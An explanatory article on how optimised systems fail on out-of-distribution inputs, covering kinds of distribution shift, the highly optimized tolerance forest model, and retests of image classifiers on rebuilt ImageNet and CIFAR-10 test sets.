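# How optimised systems handle inputs outside their expected distribution

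## Expected distributions, average error and kinds of shift

Engineers optimise a system by adjusting its settings until it performs as well as possible, on average, on the inputs they expect it to receive. Spam filters, programs that analyse chest X-rays, speech recognisers and the vision software of driverless cars are all built this way. So are some tools without machine learning, such as a formula a government agency uses to check benefit claims. A system's *expected distribution* is the range of inputs its designers planned for or trained it on, together with how often each kind occurs. An *out-of-distribution input* is absent from that distribution or very rare in it.

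A system that does well inside its expected distribution can do badly outside it. Researchers study this problem as *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs or outcomes a system was designed for and those it meets in use. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists medical imaging and self-driving cars' perception software among the critical fields where such shifts can substantially degrade performance. Distribution shift can also affect individuals, because a person's voice, face, body or income can be the unusual input.

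### Average loss

Optimisation needs a number to make small. Designers pick a loss function, which scores an output against the right answer. The simplest one for a classifier gives 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. For a forecast of shop sales it might be the squared gap between the forecast and the number sold. Call the input x, the right answer y, the system's adjustable settings θ (in a neural network, the numerical weights on its connections) and its output f(x). To optimise the system is then to

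choose θ so as to minimise E[loss(f(x), y)].

E stands for expectation, the mean over all possible cases, weighted by their probability under the expected distribution. This mean is the *average loss*, which for the 1-or-0 loss is the error rate.

Nobody can measure average error over a whole population. Developers therefore minimise the average over a training sample, called the empirical risk, and hope that this also lowers the average over the population (*Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). That hope is reasonable if future cases come from the same distribution as the sample.

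The weighting by probability has a consequence that is easy to miss. A kind of input that makes up 1% of cases can move the error rate by at most one percentage point, and an input with probability zero cannot move it at all. What the system does with such an input is a by-product of fitting everything else. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the loss in use as a sum of two terms:

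loss in use = loss on the expected distribution + price of the change in distribution.

Ordinary training optimises only the first term. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the damage that a shift can do to a system trained this way, and this limit rises in direct proportion to the distance between the two distributions. They also construct a case where the loss rises at that rate, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on distance.

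### Four kinds of shift

Each pair of an input x and a correct answer y has some probability p(x, y). This equals p(x)p(y | x), the probability of the input times the probability of the answer given the input. It also equals p(y)p(x | y), the probability of the answer times the probability of the input given the answer. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor changes. In the table, p denotes probabilities in the data behind the design, and q denotes those that have changed in use.

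| Kind of shift | Data behind the design | Data in use |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) × p(y given x) | q(x) × p(y given x) |
| Label shift | p(y) × p(x given y) | q(y) × p(x given y) |
| Concept shift | p(x) × p(y given x) | p(x) × q(y given x) |
| Subpopulation shift | groups mixed in old proportions | same groups, new proportions |

Statisticians call an input feature a covariate. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The same chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the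 two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, but it would have been of little use on real patients.

*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a pneumonia model built on chest X-rays from the summer and used in winter, when more patients have the disease. As an invented example, suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 2% of summer patients have pneumonia, a shadow means a 14% chance of the disease. If 20% of winter patients have it, and it looks the same on X-rays as it did in summer, a shadow means a 67% chance, but the summer model would still estimate 14%.

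Under *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so a translation system may need a different word depending on where it operates. Criteria for diagnosing mental illness also change over time. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the rule it is meant to learn.

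*Subpopulation shift* changes the proportions of the groups in the data but not the groups themselves. A shoe chain might tune its ordering program on branches where most customers are adults and a few are children, then open a branch beside a school, where more of the customers are children. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for testing systems under realistic shifts, shows how much accuracy can differ between groups. One of its models classified land use from satellite images and was trained on images from both the Americas and Africa. On test images, which also dated from later years, it was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

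Real shifts rarely fit just one row of the table. In *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026) compared five years of daily sales of 50 items across ten shops. The shops differed by more than chance sampling would produce, in a pattern consistent with the inputs and their relation to demand shifting together. Zhao warns that the label "covariate shift" helps only if the rule linking inputs to answers has not changed, and that people often apply the label without checking this.

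### Why no guarantee covers inputs the training data lack

Developers can sometimes correct for a shift. For covariate shift, Dive into Deep Learning describes a method that weights each training case by the ratio of its input's probability in use to its probability in training, and then retrains the model. If patients over 80 will be twice as common in use as in training, each such patient in the sample counts double. The method needs only unlabelled inputs from the new setting, but it fails for inputs that had zero probability in training, because the weight would be infinite and the sample contains no such cases to weight.

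Zhao proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee low error on inputs that never occur in training. Suppose a set of such inputs, A, makes up 10% of the inputs in use. Imagine two worlds whose right answers agree everywhere outside A and are opposite on every input in A. The training data are the same in both worlds, so any learning method produces the same system in both, and each answer that system gives on A is wrong in one world or the other. The errors on A in the two worlds therefore add up to 10 percentage points, so in at least one world the system gets 5% or more of all its inputs wrong.

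Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that worked well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole image. The training set had no close-ups. A detector could fit such a training set equally well by learning to recognise faces at any distance or by learning that a face has some background around it.

More data of the same sort does not help if it can never reveal the distinctions a system will need in use. For example, a model can fit five-digit addition perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn a yes-or-no rule over an infinite range of inputs. It shows that if training can in principle reach every input and only finitely many rules are possible, a large enough sample brings the error as low as one likes, with high probability. But if training can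 never reach some inputs, a training distribution can cover infinitely many others and still leave every learning method, at every sample size, with some true rule on which it has at least an even chance of exceeding a fixed error.

A sceptic may object that such proofs let the rule do anything on unseen inputs, while the real world is more orderly. This objection has some force against the best-known result of this type, Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem of 1996, which treats all possible labellings as equally likely, however disorderly. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) adds that one of the main versions of the theorem applies only where training and test inputs do not overlap at all, which is not what people normally mean by generalisation. But assuming an orderly world is not enough to identify the right rule. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026)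 argues that two smooth and simple rules can match throughout the range of the training data and differ beyond it, much as a straight line and a very gentle curve look alike over a short stretch. Data from far enough outside the range would tell them apart.

Any guarantee about new inputs has to rest on an assumption about how they relate to the training data. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a useful assumption must be roughly true in real problems and strong enough to improve the results. Stronger assumptions, however, are less likely to hold. Distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that Li and colleagues analyse, assumes that the shift stays within a chosen distance of the training data and minimises the worst average loss within that distance. The designer has to choose a distance large enough to cover the real shift but not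 so large that the system becomes needlessly cautious.

Even measuring a shift requires an assumption. The usual measure of concept shift averages the gap between the old rule and the new one over a set of inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the old rule is undefined for inputs absent from the old data, so an average that includes them can take any value. Their replacement mostly compares old inputs with nearby new ones. The limit on error they derive from it depends on how sharply the system's output can change between neighbouring inputs.

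Many shifts do little harm. Koh and colleagues left several real datasets out of WILDS, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different locations, because the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance. WILDS is therefore good evidence of how large the drops can be, but not of how common they are.

### A changed world and an atypical person

People often confuse two situations that call for different remedies. In one, the world changes after the system goes into service. A new device comes on the market that an advertising model has no data on, spammers write messages unlike any the filter has processed, or the lens of a traffic camera slowly wears. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender that finds a link between Oxford shoes and repayment and starts to approve everyone who wears them. Soon all the applicants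 wear Oxfords, but they are no more likely to repay than before.

In the other situation, the distribution in use is exactly the expected one, but the system may serve an *atypical person* badly from its first day onwards. An atypical person is someone whose data or behaviour is rare in the expected distribution, whether or not they belong to a recognised group. Because the distributions match, the second term in Zhao's sum is zero. The failure is part of the first term, the average loss that the developers have already judged acceptable.

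The distinction between a changed world and an atypical person can apply to any of the four kinds of shift. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes treat changes over time and over subgroups as mostly separate from whether inputs, labels or concepts have changed. In practice, a team that tracks its error rate may notice when the world changes, but errors on atypical people in an unchanged population don't make that rate rise from month to month. Retraining on fresh data can bring a changed world back inside the expected distribution, but a fresh sample of an unchanged population contains atypical people in the same small proportion as before.

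Developers can expose the second problem by measuring accuracy on each group separately, as if it were the whole population in use. The lowest result is the *worst-group accuracy*, which developers can also train for directly. The measure depends on somebody having recorded the right groups. Zhao notes that groups drawn too coarsely can hide failures inside them, and a person with a rare combination of traits may fit none of the recorded categories. Such rare kinds of case, called the long tail, can together make up a sizeable share of the total.

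### How an average can improve while some users lose

Suppose that 95% of a system's users are typical and 5% are atypical. The system makes errors on 2% of the typical users and 40% of the atypical ones, so its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. The developers then try a change that lowers the error rate for typical users to 1% but raises it for atypical users to 55%.

| Users | Share | Error before | Error after | Mistakes per 10,000 users, before | Mistakes per 10,000 users, after |
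|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 95% | 2% | 1% | 190 | 95 |
| Atypical | 5% | 40% | 55% | 200 | 275 |
| All | 100% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 390 | 370 |

The average error falls to 3.7%, so the change is an improvement by the measure the developers chose, but worst-group accuracy drops from 60% to 45%. Typical users outnumber atypical ones by 19 to 1, so each percentage point off the typical error rate offsets a rise of up to 19 points in the atypical rate, which here rose by 15. The numbers are invented, and many real changes help both groups at once, but minimising average loss means making this kind of trade when it is available.

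Whether the change improves the average also depends on the mix of users. If atypical users exceed 6.25% of the total, the change makes the average worse. At 20%, it would raise the average error from 9.6% to 11.8%. A subpopulation shift can therefore turn last year's improvement into a loss even if the system stays the same.

### Four responses to an unfamiliar input

Systems with equally high error rates on unfamiliar inputs can respond to those inputs differently. The most familiar response is a *confident error*, in which the system gives a wrong answer and assigns it high confidence. Many classifiers turn their internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across their categories. A cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of a toaster has to divide the 100 between cat and dog, and as Zhao explains, one accidentally large score is enough to produce high confidence. The percentages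 compare the categories with one another and don't necessarily measure whether the input belongs to any of them.

Systems that act over many steps can fail in a new situation by competently pursuing a goal their designers did not intend. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Because the systems keep their skill, their behaviour may not look clumsy to an observer.

A system can also *stall*, which means it stops or waits for help and leaves the case unresolved. Stalling may be the safest response for one machine on one occasion, but it may be a serious nuisance if many machines stall at once.

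The last response is *refusal*, or abstention, in which the system rejects the case or passes it to a *fallback*, the person or system that takes over. Refusal avoids a guess, but the system must first recognise that the input is unfamiliar. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be distributed over the possible cases in enough different ways, no detector can be guaranteed to work for all of them. In practice, designers set a threshold for how unfamiliar an input can be before the system rejects it. Lowering the threshold reduces wrongly accepted inputs but increases wrongly rejected ones.

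Refusals can also make the statistics misleadingly good. Zhao describes a medical classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. It is very accurate on the images it accepts but does not help the patients scanned on the new machine. If the system in the worked example refused every atypical user, its error rate among the users it served would fall from 3.9% to 2%, lower than that of the "improved" version, but one user in twenty would depend entirely on the fallback.

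## A model forest with firebreaks placed for expected sparks

Highly optimized tolerance is a mathematical theory of how tuning a system to withstand expected hazards can leave it exposed to others. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle developed it between 1998 and 2002, with living organisms and advanced technology in mind. Their standard example is a model forest whose forester knows how often fires start in each place and arranges the firebreaks accordingly. The forester optimises an average, much as a machine learning developer minimises average loss.

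### The forest model

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a square grid of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it lands on an empty cell, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to the adjacent trees, then to the trees next to those, until it has burnt the whole connected patch. Fire cannot cross empty cells, so a closed line of them acts as a firebreak. The forester wants a high *yield*, the share of cells that still hold a tree after the fire, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

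yield = share of cells planted − average share of cells burnt.

A firebreak lowers the first term, because nothing grows on it, and also lowers the second, because it limits the fire.

Suppose the forester plants trees at random. While trees are sparse, the connected patches are small and fires burn few trees, so planting more raises the yield. Around a critical density, the patches join into one that spans the grid, and a single spark can destroy much of the forest. Planting beyond that density lowers the yield, which approaches zero as the grid fills up.

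The forester can do much better by using the spark frequencies. In Carlson and Doyle's numerical example, sparks are most common in the upper left corner. Their probability falls by a factor of several hundred thousand across the grid along one axis, and even more steeply along the other. A computer program starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. The forest grows past the critical density without collapse, and the yield peaks above 0.9.

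The finished forest has more firebreaks and smaller patches where sparks are more common. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) worked out the relationship for a continuous version of the model in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*. In two dimensions, the best area for a patch is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local frequency of sparks, so patches should be 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer.

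Most fires in such a forest are small, but very occasionally a spark lands in one of the large patches and causes a huge fire. The forester is not mistaken to allow this, because extra firebreaks in the quiet region would require removing trees and would save trees only on the rare occasions when a spark fell there.

### "Robust yet fragile"

The high yield depends on the sparks falling where the forester expects. If they fall evenly over the grid, a spark is more likely to hit a large patch than a small one because the large patch covers more ground. Carlson and Doyle report that large fires then become more frequent than small ones. The forest is also very sensitive to flaws in construction, since one stray tree in a firebreak can let a fire into the next patch.

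A randomly planted forest has neither weakness, because the sizes of its fires don't depend on where the sparks fall and a few misplaced trees don't change them. But at the same density its fires are much larger on average, so this robustness is of little use to a forester who forecasts the sparks correctly.

Carlson and Doyle call systems like the designed forest "robust yet fragile" because they withstand the disturbances that their design allows for but are vulnerable to rare or unforeseen ones. In one of their examples, a computer network can cope with moderate changes in traffic or the loss of a router, but a bug in its software can badly damage it. Electric power grids also withstand most disturbances, yet small initial faults have sometimes led to failures costing billions of dollars. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents robustness and fragility as inevitably linked, rather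 than as accidents of evolution or engineering. The examples fit that claim but don't establish it, since Carlson and Doyle concede that it is hard to measure how much of a real system's behaviour comes from its design.

### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, replaced the map of the forest with a list of possible events. Event i has probability p_i. The designer spends an amount r_i of some limited resource on it, and the event then causes a loss l_i. In a slightly simplified form, the problem is to

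minimise p_1 l_1 + p_2 l_2 + …, where l_i = r_i^(−b) and r_1 + r_2 + … = R.

The number b describes how quickly protection reduces losses. If b = 1, doubling the resource halves the loss. Doyle and Carlson use b = 2 for forests, because doubling the density of firebreaks halves each patch's length and width, which quarters its area. Their formula also rescales the losses and subtracts a constant from each one, but this does not change the best split.

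At the best split, the designer cannot gain by moving a little of the resource from one event to another. The last unit spent must therefore save the same expected loss everywhere. For event i, the saving per unit is the derivative b p_i r_i^(−(1+b)). Setting this equal to the same value λ for all events gives

r_i = (b p_i / λ)^(1/(1+b)).

Since b and λ are the same for every event, r_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+b)). The fixed total then determines the amounts:

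r_i = R × p_i^(1/(1+b)) / (sum of p_j^(1/(1+b)) over all events j).

When b = 1, the exponent is one half, so protection is proportional to the square root of an event's probability. An event 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage when it happens.

Suppose b = 1, the total resource is 1, and two events have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The best split is proportional to the square roots of these probabilities, 0.995 and 0.1, so the common event gets about 0.909 and the rare one 0.091. The table compares this with an even split and a split in proportion to probability.

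| Split (common, rare) | Loss from common event | Loss from rare event | Expected loss, forecast right | Expected loss, probabilities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised (0.909, 0.091) | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 | 10.85 |
| Even (0.5, 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Proportional (0.99, 0.01) | 1.01 | 100.00 | 2.00 | 99.01 |

If the forecast is right, the optimised design loses 40% less on average than the even split. If the two probabilities are reversed, it loses more than five times as much. The even split loses 2.00 in both cases because it doesn't use the forecast.

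The optimised design gives the rare event about nine times its proportional share. The proportional split would be no better on average than the even one. Even if the forecast is wrong, the optimised design beats the even split as long as the true probability of the "rare" event stays below about 9%, roughly nine times the forecast. But designers often have little data on rare events. An event with a true probability of 9% has about a 15% chance of not appearing in a record of 20 past events.

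Doyle and Carlson warn that errors in the probabilities, especially small ones assigned to rare events, can misdirect resources, "sometimes with disastrous effects". Tuning the division of resources more finely improves performance but may also increase the risk. A company that sizes its human fallback for normal demand faces the same trade-off.

Hazards missing from the list, such as a new virus or an invasive species, are a separate problem because the existing resources may not work against them. In the simplified formula, an event with a forecast probability of zero gets no protection and causes an infinite loss if it occurs.

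### What risk aversion costs

Newman and colleagues object that maximising average yield is a questionable goal even if the forecast is perfect and the firebreaks have no gaps. Disastrous fires still occur in the optimised forest, far more often than they would if fire sizes followed a bell curve. They compare the forester to a gambler who maximises the expected return and is certain to be ruined eventually, but who could avoid ruin by accepting a lower return.

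Their alternative is to change what the forester maximises. If a fire burns a share s of the forest, the forester scores the outcome as

(1 − s)^α / α

and maximises the average score for a given amount of firebreak. Setting α = 1 amounts to maximising average yield, and lower values of α penalise large fires more heavily. For example, under the plain average a fire that burns 90% of the forest is 1.8 times as bad as one that burns half of it. With α = −3 it is about 143 times as bad. Newman and colleagues call the resulting designs "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. For any α below zero, the probability of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches the whole forest.

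In simulations on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, this protection lowered the mean yield by less than 2%. The mean yield was 0.904 for the ordinary optimum, 0.900 for the risk-averse design with α = −3, and 0.888 for the more risk-averse design with α = −5.

Newman and colleagues caution that guarding against large losses could raise the expected loss by more in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's resource model. The two-event example gives some idea of the increase. Suppose the designer minimises the average of the squared losses, so that a loss of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a loss of 1. Protection is then proportional to the cube root of probability, and the split becomes 0.822 and 0.178. The expected loss rises by 5%, from 1.20 to 1.26, while the loss from the rare event falls from 10.95 to 5.63. If the probabilities swap, the expected loss is 5.58, about half that of the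 original design but still well above the even split's 2.00.

Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a risk-averse forest would also cope better with changed sparks and with gaps in firebreaks, because its largest patches are smaller. This seems plausible to the extent that a design limits every large loss. Some objectives that sound cautious don't do this, such as minimising value-at-risk, the loss that a system exceeds only with some small chosen probability. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that designs that minimise value-at-risk are highly vulnerable to errors in the model, because the best design has a sudden jump in losses exactly at the chosen probability.

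In the two-event example, a designer who cares only about the loss exceeded at most 2% of the time can ignore an event with a forecast probability of 1%. Giving all the protection to the common event lowers the measured risk to 1.00, compared with 1.10 for the optimised design. But the rare event would then cause an infinite loss, and if its true probability were 3%, the measured risk would also be infinite.

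### Slack and the limits of the model

Real designers don't have to build at the optimum. Carlson and Doyle describe backing off from the peak yield as a common engineering strategy, which in the forest means planting fewer trees. A forester can also prepare for gaps in firebreaks or for several sparks at once, though this lowers the yield somewhat. The model shows what happens when a designer gives up all safety margin to raise the average yield, but it gives no evidence of how many designers do this.

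Carlson and Doyle write that the model is "emphatically not" meant to represent any specific system realistically, and that it is at best remotely connected with forest management. Nobody in the model fights the fire or moves the firebreaks after noticing that sparks have started to fall elsewhere. One forester plans everything, whereas many real systems have many owners with different interests. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes a version in which self-interested players make independent decisions.

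Whether some fragility is unavoidable probably depends on the system. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) found that networks with linear dynamics, where effects are proportional to their causes, cannot have the best possible robustness and the best possible performance at the same time. A designer also needs to know how much performance is lost for a given gain in robustness, and in the simulated forest a large gain in safety reduced yield very little. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) reports that the fragile regime in a model of supply chains can disappear entirely if firms have enough alternative suppliers, and describes this as a hint that fragility is "a design choice, not a fatality".

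### The dispute over power laws

In many natural and technical systems, event sizes roughly follow a *power law*, meaning that the number of events above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. Very large events are then much more common than under a bell curve. The optimised forest produces power laws even when the spark frequencies don't follow one, and Carlson and Doyle proposed that design or evolution explains many of the power laws seen in the world.

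The main rival explanation is *self-organised criticality*, in which simple local rules bring a system to a critical point without a designer. In the usual example, a sandpile, a toppling grain can topple others. At the critical point, each toppling grain sets off, on average, exactly one more, so avalanches of all sizes occur. *Re-inventing Willis* explains that the pile stays at that point because grains fall off its edges. In the forest version, trees sprout at random in empty cells, so the landscape has no planned firebreaks.

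Doyle and Carlson tested their resource model on 4,284 fires that burned on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land between 1986 and 1995. With b = 2, the model predicts that fires above a given size are 10 times as common as fires above 100 times that size. The standard self-organised forest model predicts that they are only about twice as common. The data agreed closely with the resource model. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005) later reported that historical fire catalogues and a detailed fire simulation also agreed with the theory.

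This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Newman and colleagues solved the continuous forest model exactly and found that the same 100-fold step should make fires 1,000 times rarer, which is far from the real record. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, trace the disagreement to the amount of resources. The resource model describes systems with few barriers and the continuous model those with many. That resolves the contradiction, but a theory that allows both exponents is harder to refute with fire data. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that historical fires without human intervention seem to follow much the same power law as recent ones, although nobody had designed those forests. They suggest that natural barriers may act as firebreaks, and call their conclusions about forests much more speculative than those about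 data compression.

Supporters of self-organised criticality also connect optimisation with fragility. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) argues that just-in-time production, low inventories and over-optimised timetables push systems to a point where disruptions of any size can spread. On this account, even ordinary, expected disturbances can cause a huge disruption because of how they spread. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, by contrast, much of the danger comes from sparks that depart from the forecast. That part of their argument does not depend on the disputed power laws, which they call the least consequential feature of their theory. The two-event example has only two sizes of loss, and so no power law, but the optimised design still does badly when the probabilities swap.

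## Testing image classifiers on newly collected photographs

In the forest model, a formula gives the damage from a wrong forecast. For image classifiers, researchers can measure the damage by counting mistakes on newly collected photographs. Developers normally report accuracy on a *test set*, labelled images kept out of training. These usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a high score is weak evidence of accuracy on photographs from elsewhere.

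Two of the most widely used collections are CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000 categories such as "goldfish" and "throne". By 2019, developers had competed on both for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them. They had started with CIFAR-10 alone in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), partly because its makers had documented their methods well.

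### Rebuilding the test sets

Recht and colleagues first gathered candidate images from the original sources. For CIFAR-10, they used Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the dataset had been drawn, and matched the mix of search keywords within each category. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr and kept only pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals, because objects such as mobile phones have changed in appearance.

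Many search results don't show what the searcher asked for, so people have to sort them. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did this in place of the students who had labelled the original dataset. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the definition of a category and picked the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is the image's *selection frequency*. Workers also judged a sample of the original test images, and the team then chose ten new images per category so that the spread of selection frequencies was similar to that of the originals. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 set had about 2,000.

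Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of the 2019 scores.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
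| ImageNet | Best in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs was equal to about five years of progress. In a small experiment, people labelled the CIFAR-10 images that classifiers most often got wrong, and they did about as well on the new images as on the original ones.

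### Why overfitting was an unlikely cause

Chance could not explain such drops. With 10,000 images, random variation should move a score by at most about one point in 95% of cases and two points in 99.99%.

The obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test set. Developers try many designs and keep those that score best, so over the years they might have fitted their classifiers to peculiarities of those particular images. In that case, the latest classifiers should have overfitted the most, and their advantage over older ones should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking of classifiers hardly changed, and the scores closely followed two straight lines:

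CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument against overfitting. If overfitting had inflated every classifier's score by the same amount, the lines would have the same slopes.

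The researchers' preferred explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images matters, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the images that workers had picked most often, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 11.8 points lower on the earlier set matched to the original. They had checked all three sets for wrong labels.

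### How the selection of images added to the drop

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Votes from ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would pick an image. For example, an image that 60% would pick has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight votes. The Flickr pool probably contained many such images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered most of them out. Eight votes were therefore more likely to overstate that share for a new image than for an old one, and matching the votes produced a test set of less recognisable images.

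Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher frequency for the new set. After a statistical correction for the remaining noise, the unexplained drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. Some of those 3.6 points may also come from the sorting. For example, some workers pick more images than others regardless of what the images show, and standards may have changed in the years between the two rounds.

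So most of the drop on ImageNet came from images that people were also less likely to assign to the category. This makes the retest a less faithful repeat of the original than it first appeared, but it still shows a weakness in the classifiers, because the new images were correctly labelled and a difference of under five points in how often people picked them accompanied a loss of about eight points in accuracy.

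The correction also weakens the evidence against overfitting. It lowers the slope for ImageNet from about 1.1 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, so newer classifiers no longer clearly improve more on the new test than on the old one. Serious overfitting would make them improve less on the new test, but the corrected slope doesn't clearly show that either.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship held after the correction and turned out to be common. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data in experiments with more than 3,000 trained models. The unfamiliar data included rebuilt test sets, images with artificial fog, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. A straight line fitted the results very closely in most cases. For 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on the rebuilt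 test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new images.

Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding similar ones in the training data, fell on the same line as neural networks. Longer training, different settings or more training data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. Existing theory did not predict this, because a limit on how much a shift can reduce accuracy, like the one Li and colleagues proved, allows accuracy to land anywhere within a range.

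The fit is best when accuracy is on a *probit* scale, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose that each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and that the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve in both test sets, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v.

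Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. u depends on how widely difficulty varies in each set, and v depends on how much harder the new set is on average.

With u = 1 and v = −0.45, the formula reproduces all three new CIFAR-10 scores in the table to within about 0.2 points. The best classifier loses 2.9 points and the oldest loses 12.5, but on the formula's scale both fall by the same amount. Recht and colleagues stress that their model is an illustration and may not be the true explanation.

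Miller and colleagues also found shifts that did not follow the pattern. When they added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images independently, a line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. When the noise instead matched the way pixels vary together in the photographs, the line explained 93%. This agrees with their mathematical model, in which a line appears if the shift rescales the variation in the data evenly but may not if the shift changes the structure of that variation.

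### Effective robustness

Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the old test and 75% on the new one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on new images, but it loses 14 points to the first one's five. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that separates general accuracy from the ability to cope with a shift. *Effective robustness* is the height of a classifier above the line:

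effective robustness = new accuracy − new accuracy predicted from old accuracy.

The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary classifiers. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs on a stretched scale similar to the probit, but Recht and colleagues' simpler ImageNet line is enough for an example. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores 75% on the old test and 63% on the new one. The line predicts a new score of 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63.05%, so the classifier's effective robustness is about zero. Its developers then retrain it with a method meant to make it more robust, and it scores 70% on the old test and 62% on the new one. The line predicts 57.5% for an old score of 70%, so effective robustness is now 62 − 57.5 = 4.5 points.

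In this example the gap between the two tests narrows from 12 points to 8, but the classifier gets fewer new images right than before. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on the new images *relative robustness*, which here is −1 point. They argue that a useful method has to raise both measures.

Classifiers trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image had this combination in practice. On a test that used neighbouring frames of a video, their average effective robustness was 6.7 points, but their average relative robustness was −8.5 points.

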